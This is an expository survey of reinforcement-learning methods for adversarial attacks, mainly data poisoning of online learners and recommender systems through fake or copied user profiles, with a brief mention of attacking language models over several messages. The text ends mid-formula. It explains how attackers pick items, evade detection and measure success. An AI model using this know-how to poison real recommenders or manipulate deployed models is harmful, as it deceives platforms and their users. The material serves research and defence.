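# Reinforcement learning for generating adversarial input sequences against deployed models

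## Attacking a model through its outputs: the basic concepts

An adversarial input is one designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong. It may be an image that a classifier mislabels, a string of purchases that lifts one product in a shop's recommendations, or a message that gets a language model to write what its developer trained it to refuse. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to adversarial inputs by treating an attack as a series of decisions. They have a program attempt the attack many times and score each attempt from the outputs of the model under attack, called the victim. This training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action from the current state of the attack.

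An attacker with a copy of the victim model has less need for reinforcement learning, because they can calculate which change to an input does the most damage. But many operators keep their models on their own servers, where customers can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Reinforcement learning still works in this setting because the reward can be computed from the outputs alone.

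### What an attacker can see and change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes the input to a deployed model, whose parameters stay fixed. For example, a spammer might misspell a word to get a message past a filter. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker changes the data from which the model learns. The taxonomy describes an early attack in which spam full of words from ordinary mail entered a filter's training data, after which the filter flagged more legitimate messages.

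Some attackers can alter more than the training data. In federated learning, many devices train one model together by sending updates to a central server, so an attacker who controls a device can tamper with the updates it sends. The taxonomy's term for this is model poisoning.

For an attacker who learns by trial and error, the main practical difference between evasion and poisoning is how long feedback takes. In evasion, a fixed classifier returns its output immediately, and the attacker can try again. Poisoned data has no effect until the operator chooses to retrain the model.

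Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Real attackers rarely know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send queries and read the outputs but knows little or nothing else. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resembles the training set.

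White-box access allows gradient-based attacks. A gradient is a list of derivatives that show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the input so that the output moves towards the desired one. An attacker without the parameters cannot compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it by querying the model with many slightly different inputs. Another option is to train a surrogate (a local model that stands in for the victim), attack that, and hope the attack transfers to the victim.

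The difficulty of the attack depends on what the model returns. Some models return a confidence score, so the attacker can learn from a failed attempt. If the score for "malicious" falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the last change helped. Other models return only the final label, which doesn't show whether a change helped unless the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure comes from research on direct optimization methods, which reinforcement learning has to compete with.

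### A recommender as the victim

Most studies that train a poisoning attack by reinforcement learning target recommenders, which are systems that suggest products, films or songs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) define the usual version of the task in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*. The system stores the items each user has chosen, in order. From this sequence it predicts the user's next choice and returns a ranked list of K items. Someone who has just bought a tent and a sleeping bag might see a camping stove at the top of the list.

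The system learns such patterns from its users' behaviour, and anyone who can open an account can supply some of it. A fake user profile is a sequence of interactions that an attacker enters through an account he controls. Usually he wants to promote a target item, which means getting it into real users' recommendation lists. The standard measure of success is the hit ratio, the share of users whose top-K recommendations contain the target item; Zhang and colleagues call it the display rate. The attacker cannot see other people's lists, so he estimates the hit ratio from the lists of accounts he controls, known as spy users.

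Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, formulate the attacker's task as one optimization inside another. In the inner problem, the operator fits the recommender to all the data, real and fake, while in the outer problem the attacker chooses the fake data so that the fitted model does what the attacker wants. This nesting means that studying poisoning takes a lot of computation, because measuring exactly how well a set of fake profiles works requires training a recommender on it.

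Wang and colleagues write that an attacker is constrained by knowledge, cost and the need to stay unnoticed. Accounts cost money, and a profile with 500 clicks on a single product looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap the number of fake accounts and the number of interactions per account. They also assume that the attacker gets only limited feedback and does not know when the operator retrains the model.

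Zhang and colleagues also make a much more generous assumption, that the attacker can read every user's full activity history. They call their setting black-box because the model's architecture and parameters stay hidden, but by the NIST definitions an attacker with that much of the training data looks closer to gray-box. In a shop with public reviews, anyone can collect some of this history, but not private clicks and purchases. The label "black-box" therefore leaves out much of what an attacker needs, and readers have to check each study's assumptions to find out.

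### The attack as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process, which the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines by five parts. For a fake user profile, the parts are as follows.

- The state is the situation in which the attacker must choose. Here it is the list of items already in the profile.
- An action is one choice, here the next item.
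- The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. While the profile is still growing there is no chance involved: it gains the chosen item.
- The reward is a number that follows each action. It may be zero until the profile is complete and the victim has retrained, and then equal the hit ratio among the spy users.
- The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are.

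The same setup applies to other victim models. Against an image classifier, the state can be the current version of the image and the action an edit to it. Against a language model, the state can be the conversation so far and the action the next message.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. For an attack this is partly a fiction. The outcome also depends on the victim's parameters and on what thousands of genuine users did that week, and the attacker sees neither. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calls such problems partially observed and notes that solving them exactly is computationally very difficult. The simplest way round is to treat a stretch of past observations as if it were the state. Zhang and colleagues make a similar simplification when they define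 the state as the sequence of actions so far. (The control formulation of poisoning, by contrast, takes the victim's parameters themselves as the state.)

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, each discounted by its distance:

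G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Three families of training method recur in the attack literature.

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for every state and action: the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The program starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step it sees a reward r and a new state s′, and it corrects the old estimate by a fraction η of the error:

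Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, except for some random choices during training that keep the program exploring. If there are many states, a neural network must replace the table of estimates, and Murphy warns that the procedure may then diverge.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using the table. The program runs its current policy, observes the return, and raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to how good the return was. The gradient is the derivative of the policy's probabilities with respect to its parameters, which the attacker has. The calculation uses no derivative of the victim model, so a policy-gradient attack can be black-box and is not a "gradient-based attack" in the sense given above. Gradient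 estimates vary a lot from one batch of attempts to the next, which can make learning slow.

Actor-critic methods try to reduce the noise. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second function, trained alongside it, that estimates the expected return from each state. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that after each action, the program compares the result with the critic's estimate and uses the difference to update the actor. An action gets credit for doing better than expected, so a decent return that the critic already predicted changes the actor little. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method.

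### Three items and one late reward

A small invented example shows where the trouble starts. An attacker fills a fake profile with three items, one at a time. The first two choices earn nothing. After the third, the operator retrains the recommender, and 12 of the attacker's 100 spy users find the target item in their lists. The reward at the third step is therefore 0.12. With a discount of 0.9, the return seen from the first step is

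0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 0.12 = 0.0972

From the second step it is 0.108, and from the third it is the full 0.12.

Suppose the first item produced the reward and the third made no difference. A basic policy-gradient method cannot determine this from one attempt. It makes all three choices more likely, and it gives the third nearly a quarter more credit than the first because the third is closer to the reward. Setting the discount to 1 would remove this bias toward later choices, but all three would then get 0.12 regardless of their effect.

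Q-learning has the same difficulty in a different form. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, the program repeats the same three choices with the same result, and it corrects each error in full (η = 1) after each choice.

| Step | Reward | Return from this step | Estimate after attempt 1 | After attempt 2 | After attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0 | 0.0972 | 0 | 0 | 0.0972 |
| Second item | 0 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
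| Third item | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The reward travels back one step per attempt, so the first choice looks worthless until the third attempt, and each attempt may require retraining the victim again. Even then, the estimates only record what followed each choice. To learn that the third item has no effect, the program has to try the same first two items with a different third one and get 0.12 again.

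It won't get exactly 0.12 again, either. If the 100 spy users behave like a random sample, the measured hit ratio has a standard error of about 0.03 when the true ratio is 0.12. A second profile that scores 0.15 may be better or may have scored higher by chance.

The reward here is delayed. It arrives only after several actions (three in this toy version), so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Working this out is called the credit assignment problem. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out that most methods use recency as a heuristic, and so reinforce whatever happened shortly before success. This is misleading when an early action was the decisive one. Credit assignment is harder in longer sequences. In a profile of 15 items, the same final reward of 0.12 would shrink to about 0.027 at the first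 choice, and any of the 14 other choices could also have been responsible for it.

Sparse reward is a different problem, in which the reward is zero for nearly all attempts. The reward in the example so far is not sparse, because the attacker finishes a profile, waits, and gets a usable number. But if 999 in every 1,000 profiles left the target item off every spy user's list, an attacker who tried 500 profiles at random would have about a 61% chance of never seeing a reward above zero. In that case, every return is zero and there is no credit to assign. The basic policy-gradient update is zero, and the Q-learning estimates stay where they began.

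Reward can be sparse without being delayed. An attacker who makes a single change to an image and gets back only a label learns immediately whether the change worked, and it almost never does. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses sparsity with delay. The usual definition, which Murphy also gives, may contribute to the confusion. It says that a sparse reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so a reward that comes reliably at the end of every long episode also counts as sparse, because all the steps before the last earn nothing. Counting how many whole attempts earn a reward, rather than how many steps, separates sparsity from delay. The two can occur together, as when an attack on a language model takes many messages and seldom succeeds.

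The remedies also differ, since delay calls for a better way of dividing credit and sparsity calls for a way of finding some reward in the first place. One answer to sparsity is reward shaping, which adds small bonuses for apparent progress. Carelessly chosen bonuses do harm. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing program that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A safe form of shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When the discounted bonuses are added up over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ of the starting state, whatever path the program took. The best policy for the shaped reward is therefore also the best for the original one, although a poor guess may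 still slow learning.

### What to ask of a learned attack

How much a published attack proves depends first on where its reward came from. The reward may come from the victim model, a surrogate, or an estimate of what retraining would have done. A policy trained with rewards from a surrogate has learned to beat the surrogate, so researchers still need to test it against the victim.

The number of queries also matters. Murphy notes that value-based and policy-gradient methods may both need a great many interactions before they find a good policy. That may be feasible against a fixed classifier, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that retraining an online recommender once takes from a few hours to days. At one retraining a day, 1,000 separate attempts would take nearly three years, so they train against a simulator. A policy may need a huge number of queries during training and very few for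 each new target afterwards, so a study that reports only the second figure understates how many queries the attack needs.

The attacker's assumed knowledge deserves the same suspicion. A paper may assume that the attacker sees scores rather than only labels, holds the victim's training data, or knows which family of models the victim belongs to and so uses a surrogate that resembles it.

Finally, a success rate means little unless it is compared with those of other attacks. Beating random choices shows that the policy learned something, but not that reinforcement learning is worth using, since it requires far more resources than a heuristic attack, which follows a fixed hand-written rule such as pairing the target item with popular ones. A fair comparison includes good heuristics, gradient-based attacks on a surrogate, and the direct black-box optimizers, all with the same budget of queries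 and fake accounts. The optimizers matter most when the attack is hardly sequential. If the victim stays fixed and the attacker wants only one input that scores well, the task is to maximize an unknown function. Murphy describes Bayesian optimization, which is designed to do this in as few evaluations as possible. Reinforcement learning is easier to justify when early choices change what later ones can achieve, or when one trained policy can be reused on many new inputs.

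## Theory: poisoning as a control problem

The attacker with the fake profile could not see the victim's parameters or what genuine users were doing that week. Theorists have mostly started with a much better-informed attacker, who reads the parameters after every update and chooses the next piece of training data accordingly. This attacker is steering the victim's parameters, a kind of problem for which engineers had already developed control theory.

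### Training data as a control input

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, took that mathematics from optimal control, the field that works out, for instance, which thrusts bring a rocket into orbit on the least fuel. A control problem has a state x, an input u that the controller picks at each step, and a rule f for what happens next:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Every step has a running cost, the final state has a terminal cost, and the controller seeks the inputs that minimize the total. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped. For poisoning, Zhu takes the victim's model as the state, the training data as the input, and the victim's learning algorithm as f. The running cost measures how much the attacker altered the data, and the terminal cost measures how far the final model falls short of what the attacker wanted.

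The number of decisions the attacker makes depends on how the victim learns. If the operator trains once on a fixed data set, the whole data set is a single input and the problem has one step. Zhu calls this case "degenerate" and notes that it is equivalent to the nested optimization that other researchers had already used for poisoning. If the victim instead updates its model after each example, each example is a separate input and the attacker makes a sequence of choices.

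Evasion fits the same template, with f adding the pixel changes to the image. This is again a single step. Zhu finds the problem more interesting when the attacker makes several edits whose order matters. For example, cropping and then rotating a picture gives a different result from rotating and then cropping it.

Zhu also names several limits. An attack written as a control problem can still be hard to solve, because learning algorithms are usually complicated, nonlinear systems, and a gray-box or black-box attacker does not fully know f. Reinforcement learning can then find approximate solutions if the attacker can probe the victim. The formulation also assumes that costs add up over the steps, but detection often doesn't work that way. The fiftieth odd purchase from one account may set off an alarm when the first forty-nine did not. An attacker can account for this by including a running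 count in the state, but this makes the state larger and the problem harder. Finally, the victim in most of this work keeps learning as before and does not detect the attack or respond to it.

### An attacker who watches the stream

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020) treat poisoning as a control problem for a victim that learns from a stream of data. (This is Xuezhou Zhang, not the Zhang of the recommender study.) At each step, the environment draws a data point z at random from a distribution P. The attacker sees z and the victim's current model θ, and replaces z with an altered point a. The victim then updates its model on a.

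As a Markov decision process, the state is the pair (θ, z), the action is the altered point a, and the running cost is

g = (size of the change from z to a) + λ × (failure of the model to meet the attacker's goal)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal relative to the effort. The attacker minimizes the expected sum of these costs, discounted by γ per step. The problem is Markov here because the state contains everything relevant to the future. The next model depends only on θ and a, and the next data point is an independent draw.

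The attacker knows the victim's update rule, its current parameters and all the data so far. He doesn't know the data distribution P or any future point, and he cannot alter a point the victim has already used. To plan, he has to estimate P from the points he has seen. He then builds a surrogate that combines an exact copy of the victim's update rule with data simulated from the estimated distribution. Zhang and colleagues compare three attackers.

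- The greedy attacker picks the altered point that minimizes the cost of the current step and ignores everything later.
- The planning attacker uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, looks at the result and plans again. He draws one imagined future of h data points, uses a nonlinear programming solver to find the best h alterations for it, and makes the first.
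- The learning attacker trains a policy on the surrogate with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for actions that can take any value in a continuous range. Here the critic rates individual actions, and training moves the actor towards the cheaper ones. The attacker trains once, before the attack begins, and then uses the policy without changing it.

The benchmark is a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the entire future stream and optimizes all the alterations together. No real attacker could do this, so its cost serves as a lower bound for the others. The bound is only approximate, because a nonlinear solver can stop at a local optimum.

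### Why it pays to accept a cost early

Zhang and colleagues first tested their attacks on a victim that sorts numbers into two clusters. The genuine data came from two bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The victim's cluster centres started at −2 and +2, so ordinary learning would pull them inwards, while the attackers wanted to move them out to −3 and +3. All the attackers faced the same stream of 500 points.

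| Attacker | Cumulative cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3372 | 11% |
| Learned policy (DDPG) | 1267 | 99.5% |
| Planning | 1265 | 99.6% |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 | 100% |

The difference of 2 between planning and the learned policy is not meaningful on a single stream. The gap between those two and the greedy attacker is very large, and it comes from the first part of the attack. The planner and the learned policy began with large alterations that quickly moved the centres to their targets, then needed only smaller ones to hold them there. The greedy attacker altered each point only slightly and never got the centres close to their targets.

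A simplified version with only one cluster centre shows why. The centre starts at −2, the attacker wants it at −3, and every genuine point is −1. As in the real test, the centre moves 1% of the way towards each new point, λ is 10, γ is 0.99, and both parts of the cost are squared distances. The following figures come from solving this problem exactly, over an unlimited number of steps.

| Attacker | First point entered | Cost of first step | Cost per step in the long run | Total discounted cost |
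|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −1 | 10.2 | 40 | 2,340 |
| Greedy | −1.1 | 10.2 | 33 | 2,110 |
| Optimal | −4.0 | 18.5 | 3.9 | 696 |

A large alteration carries a high penalty and moves the centre by only a hundredth of the distance, so the greedy attacker alters the data very little. The centre drifts away from the target, and his penalty is 33 per step from then on. The optimal attacker accepts nearly twice the penalty at the first step, but the resulting shift lasts because only 1% of it fades with each new point. Once the centre is near −2.7, he holds it there with a penalty of about 4 per step.

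Zhang and colleagues then ran the attackers on ten real-data tasks, five with a logistic regression classifier as the victim and five with a clustering algorithm. The data ranged from banknote measurements to images of handwritten digits, which they compressed to 30 numbers each. The attackers had 1,000 data points from before the attack, which then ran for 300 steps. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers capped the planner's total computing time at the time it took to train the policy. On seven tasks, this limit let the planner look 80 steps ahead. It matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven, and the learned policy was close behind on most.

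On the other three, all logistic regression with 25 or more features, the planner had enough compute to look only 20 steps ahead, and the learned policy beat it. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 20 steps carry about 18% of the weight of all future costs, and the first 80 carry about 55%. So reinforcement learning won where planning took too much computation, and with a faster computer the planner might have won those three as well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that planning suits moderate-sized problems where the victim updates perhaps once a day, and that a learned policy suits large problems with frequent updates.

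### A better greedy attacker

The greedy attacker did badly on all ten tasks, with costs only slightly below those of no attack. Some of this is due to how Zhang and colleagues define the greedy attacker. In the logistic regression tasks, their running cost depends on the model before the update, which the current alteration cannot affect. Read literally, this definition means the attacker should change nothing. In the clustering tasks, the cost does include the updated model, but it ignores that model's effect on later steps.

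Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, used a stronger version of the greedy attacker. Their attacker changes the labels of the training data but not the inputs. It looks only one step ahead, but multiplies the harm at that step by a weight to account for later harm. The attacker tunes this weight beforehand in simulations based on past data. For a linear victim, they derived a weight equal to the number of steps over which the victim forgets, which was 50 in their main experiments.

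With this correction, the greedy attacker came close to the clairvoyant one. Margiotta and colleagues compared strategies on three synthetic victims: a linear model, a perceptron (a linear model with a squashing function on its output) and a small two-layer neural network. On the first two, greedy attacks had the second-lowest running cost, just above that of clairvoyant attacks. Their solver could not compute a clairvoyant attack on the neural network. A constant attack, which makes the same alteration regardless of what the victim does, had the highest running cost.

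The learned attack used TD3, an improved relative of DDPG. It performed worse than the greedy attack and needed longer data streams and more computation. Its state included all the victim's parameters, but the network had too many, so the policy received only those from the final layer. Margiotta and colleagues call reinforcement learning impractical against large architectures for this reason. They tested only the greedy attack on real images and larger victims.

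The two sets of results are compatible. In the one-centre example, a shift in the centre shrinks by 1% at each step and discounting reduces its weight by another 1%, so its total effect is about 50 times its effect on the next step. A greedy attacker that weights the next-step effect by this factor has a total cost of 725, compared with 2,110 without the weighting and 696 for the optimum. An attacker has to take the future into account, but a single fixed weight may be enough when the victim forgets at a steady, known rate. Training a policy is worthwhile only where no such shortcut exists.

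### The cost of misjudging the data

The planner and the learned policy both depend on an estimate of P. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what a wrong estimate can cost. Let ε be the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, added up over all possible data points. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 2 for distributions that have nothing in common. Let C_max be the largest possible cost of one step. If the attacker finds the best policy for the estimated distribution and uses it on the real stream, its cost exceeds that of the truly best policy by at most

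γ C_max ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof extends the simulation lemma, a standard reinforcement learning result that compares the value of one fixed policy in two slightly different environments. At each step, the real and imagined streams disagree on ε/2 of the probability. In the worst case, a disagreement leads to the maximum cost at every later step, for a total of C_max/(1 − γ). One step of disagreement therefore contributes at most γ(ε/2)C_max/(1 − γ). The disagreement can recur at every later step, and summing the discounted series divides by 1 − γ again, which gives a bound of γC_max ε/(2(1 − γ)²) for one policy.

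On the imagined stream, the attacker's policy does at least as well as the policy that is best on the real stream, because he chose it for the imagined one. It can do worse on the real stream only if the estimate made his policy look better than it is or the best policy look worse than it is. Each of these errors is at most the amount just derived, so his policy falls short of the best one by at most twice that amount, which is the bound.

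The bound is very weak. Costs lie between 0 and C_max, so the total discounted costs of any two policies differ by at most C_max/(1 − γ). The theorem improves on this trivial limit only if γε/(1 − γ) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, ε must be less than about 0.01.

Hardly any attacker could estimate a distribution that well. Suppose the stream draws evenly from just 100 possible points and the attacker has seen 1,000 draws. His estimate will typically have an ε of about 0.25, which is 25 times too large. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so he would need about 625,000 draws. If the data is continuous, he has to smooth his list of past points first, because a list of any length and a smooth curve count as entirely different distributions (ε = 2).

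*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows where the usual proof of the lemma loses precision. At every step, the proof adds a new share of probability on which the two environments differ, and after enough steps the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the environments still match, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps and can never fall below zero. This gives the best possible bound for a single policy. It doesn't rescue the poisoning result, because comparing two policies requires doubling the bound, which then improves on the trivial limit only for ε below about 0.02.

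In the experiments, planners with 1,000 data points matched the clairvoyant attacker on seven of ten tasks, far better than the theorem can guarantee. This is probably because the bound covers every possible environment, including one where a single unexpected event leads permanently to the worst state. In these tests, if the attacker misjudges one data point, the victim's model ends up only slightly away from where he expected, and he can correct it at the next step. The theorem does establish that the loss shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, but an attacker with a realistic amount of data cannot use it to predict how well the attack will go. A bound of similar form exists for attacks on federated learning.

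### When the steps are real

A poisoning attack with many steps amounts to a single decision if the attacker learns nothing between one step and the next. An attacker who knows the victim's update rule and all the future data can predict every state, so he can choose all the alterations in advance. A policy that reacts to the state then has no advantage over a fixed list of alterations.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this case. The attacker knows the whole stream, including its order, and may alter at most K points. The victim updates after every example, but the attacker solves one optimization over the entire stream, using derivatives that measure how a change to one point affects every later model. Searching every choice of positions is impractical, since there are over a billion billion ways to choose 10 positions in a stream of 300.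 Wang and Chaudhuri therefore search only certain patterns, such as one unbroken run of altered points, or a run at the start followed by evenly spaced ones.

Even when there is only one decision, attackers who exploited the order of the data did much more damage than those who treated the stream as an unordered set. Victims whose learning rate dropped quickly were more vulnerable, presumably because a few examples then determine most of what the model learns. The attacker's goal also affects which positions to alter. If only the final model matters, a run of alterations at a well-chosen point may be enough. If the victim is in use throughout, the attacker has to keep its model wrong the whole time, so further alterations that serve as reminders become worthwhile.

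The problem becomes truly sequential when something unpredictable happens between choices and the attacker can respond to it. How much this matters varies. In the two-cluster test, knowing the future saved the clairvoyant attacker less than 1%, because each data point moved the model so little that random variation in individual points mostly averaged out.

Poisoning can be much faster when the attacker adapts to what the victim has learned. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who tampers with the rewards of a Q-learning program to teach it a bad policy. Suppose he wants the wrong behaviour in one remote state. If he ignores what the program has learned so far, he has to wait until random exploration takes it there, and the proven bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states.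 An attacker who watches the program's estimates can first teach it to walk to the remote state and then teach it the wrong action, and the number of steps then grows only polynomially. For this attack, he must be allowed to make larger changes to the rewards, and he can target only a small number of states.

By this standard, the three-item fake profile is one decision, because the attacker sees nothing new between items and could choose all three together. Building the profile item by item may still be a good way to search, because the number of possible profiles is huge and a policy can learn which items go well together. A direct optimizer over whole profiles is a fair baseline for comparison. However, an attacker who adds a few profiles, reads the spy users' lists after retraining and then decides what to add next faces a sequence of decisions.

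### Weaker attackers and active defenders

Zhang and colleagues give their attacker white-box access, which removes most of the difficulty of attacking a deployed model. The attacker can read θ at every step and compute exactly how far the victim is from the goal, so his feedback is neither sparse nor delayed. He also knows the update rule, so his surrogate is accurate in everything except the data distribution, and he can train a policy on it without querying the victim. The experiments therefore compare reinforcement learning with planning as ways to solve a known problem efficiently. They do not show whether reinforcement learning can discover how an unknown victim behaves.

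Their attacker may also alter every data point that the victim learns from. Someone with a few hundred accounts in a large shop has far less power. Margiotta and colleagues analyse their greedy attack on a linear victim when the attacker controls only a share ρ of each batch. For large batches, this has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's penalty for each alteration by 1/ρ. If the penalty is set so that full control moves the victim halfway to the attacker's target, control of 10% of the data moves it about 9% of the way. This assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the clean data and so doesn't push harder to compensate.

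Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, start from a similar restriction and ask what the defender can guarantee. The attacker controls each data point with a small fixed probability, but still sees everything and may adapt to it. This assumption is sensible for a guarantee because a limit on the strongest attacker also holds for weaker ones.

Bose and colleagues use a method that resembles the safe form of reward shaping. The defender picks any function λ(θ) of the model's parameters (unrelated to the weight λ above) and, at each step, adds the expected change in λ to the harm done. Over a long run the changes cancel, so the average harm can't exceed the largest value of this sum for any model and any poisoned point. The defender then looks for the λ that gives the lowest limit. With 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three simple attacks on linear image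 classifiers all did less damage than the limit allowed. The harm from the worst possible attack lies somewhere between the damage these attacks did and the limit. Bose and colleagues can compute such limits for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and leave deep networks to future work.

Recent work has also begun to add the opponent missing from Zhu's formulation. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat poisoning as a game in which the victim learns a series of tasks and the attacker poisons some of them. The defender chooses how far each new task may pull the model from its previous state. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, in some cases no defence of this type can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer. The defender can't distinguish the attack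 from a genuine change in the data, so a defence that blocks the attack also keeps the model from learning the genuine change.

The defender does better if the attacker can strike only a limited number of times. Hu and Duan prove that the model still converges then, however large each alteration is, if the defender compares consecutive updates and rejects the suspicious ones. It also converges when the attacker poisons many tasks but adds only noise of limited size that averages to zero. In theory, then, the most worrying attacker is persistent and pushes steadily in one direction. The far-sighted attackers in the two-cluster test behaved much like this once they had the centres where they wanted them.

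## Recommender experiments in which the victim supplies the reward

Unlike the attackers in the control studies, an attacker outside a shop cannot read the parameters of the victim recommender. He can still train a policy, without a surrogate model or a theory of how the victim learns, by carrying out the attack and observing what his spy users are recommended. The policy composes a few fake user profiles, which the attacker enters into the recommender. He then uses the hit ratio among the spy users as the reward to update the policy, and repeats the process.

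This design has two difficulties. First, catalogues are huge. One version of Book-Crossing, a public record of readers and their books, lists 306,776 titles, so there are about 10⁸⁸ ways to fill a profile of 16 books. Second, the attacker gets back a single number for a large batch of choices.

### Trees over items and over people

Two attacks from 2020 established the approach that later work followed. In one of them, *PoisonRec*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) defined the state as the sequence of fake behaviour so far and the action as the next item, and computed the reward from the recommender's output. They arranged the possible actions in a binary tree to make the catalogue manageable. To choose one of the 306,776 books, a policy could start at the top of such a tree and turn left or right 19 times. What the policy learns at a high branch affects every item below it, so it can improve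 without trying each item separately.

Song and colleagues report good results for PoisonRec against eight recommendation algorithms on four datasets. Their scores are hard to compare with later ones because, according to *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), PoisonRec is measured by a count of recommendations rather than the hit ratio. The most useful comparison comes from a later study that ran PoisonRec again.

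In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) copied real profiles from another service instead of inventing them. To promote a film, their CopyAttack copies the history of someone who watched it on the other service. The state is the target film and the people already copied. Each action specifies whom to copy next and how much of that person's history to keep around the target film, from 10% to all of it. After every three copied profiles, the attacker reads the recommendation lists of 50 spy users and uses their hit ratio as the reward.

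The policy now has to choose among people, and the larger experiment had 478,471 of them, all Netflix users. Fan and colleagues also used a tree, but theirs groups people with similar tastes. Its six levels imply about nine branches at each fork, so the policy picks a person by making six choices of about nine options each. A mask excludes everyone who never watched the target film.

In the smaller experiment, which copied users of the film site Flixster into the MovieLens ratings data, CopyAttack reached a hit ratio of 0.260 for top-20 lists, compared with 0.194 without the tree. In the Netflix experiment, the full version took about three hours and reached 0.270, while the version without a tree had not finished after 48 hours.

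The other ablations show less benefit from the learned policy. When Fan and colleagues turned off trimming in the Flixster experiment, the hit ratio fell to 0.086, below the 0.117 achieved by copying whole histories from random people who had watched the film. Learning whom to copy therefore did not help there by itself. A fixed rule that copied random viewers and kept 70% of each history scored 0.177, so much of the attack's strength came from trimming the histories.

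Even after trimming, the copied histories averaged 695 films, compared with about 23 for a genuine user of the target site. The 30 fake accounts were 0.16% of users, but they added nearly 5% to the site's interactions. Fan and colleagues copied real histories because detectors easily spot invented ones, but a new account with 30 times the usual activity might well attract attention too.

### Two levels of choice and one late reward

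*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) returns to building profiles item by item. Its attack, KGAttack, uses a knowledge graph, which is a database that links items through public facts they share, such as two films having the same director. Each profile starts with the target item. The state is the profile so far, which a neural network processes in order.

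In each action, the policy first picks an anchor from the items already in the profile, then picks a new item from a pool of the anchor's neighbours in the graph. For MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings, the pool held 200 of the 3,532 films. Since any new item can be the next anchor, a profile can move gradually away from the target item. To keep it from drifting too far, the program overrides the policy's choice of anchor at some steps and uses the target item instead.

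If T is the number of steps in a profile, the reward at step t is

rₜ = (1/|Û|) Σ HR(û, v\*, k) if t = T − 1, and 0 if t = 0, …, T − 2

Here Û is the set of spy users and v\* is the target item. HR equals 1 if the target item is in the top k of spy user û's list, and 0 otherwise. This is the same kind of reward as in the three-item example. It is delayed, arriving after every finished batch of profiles, though Chen and colleagues call it sparse.

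KGAttack trains its policy with PPO, using a critic that estimates the final reward from an unfinished profile. Suppose a profile of 16 choices ends with a hit ratio of 0.40, and the critic estimated 0.30 at every point before the sixth choice and 0.40 at every point after it. Ignoring the discount, each of the first six choices gets credit for the 0.10 difference, and the last ten get none. Used this way, the critic can't separate the sixth choice's contribution from those of the five before it. It also has to be trained on the same few rewards as the policy.

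PPO also limits how far one batch of rewards can move the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be the credit from the critic. For each action, training maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ψ, 1 + ψ)A)

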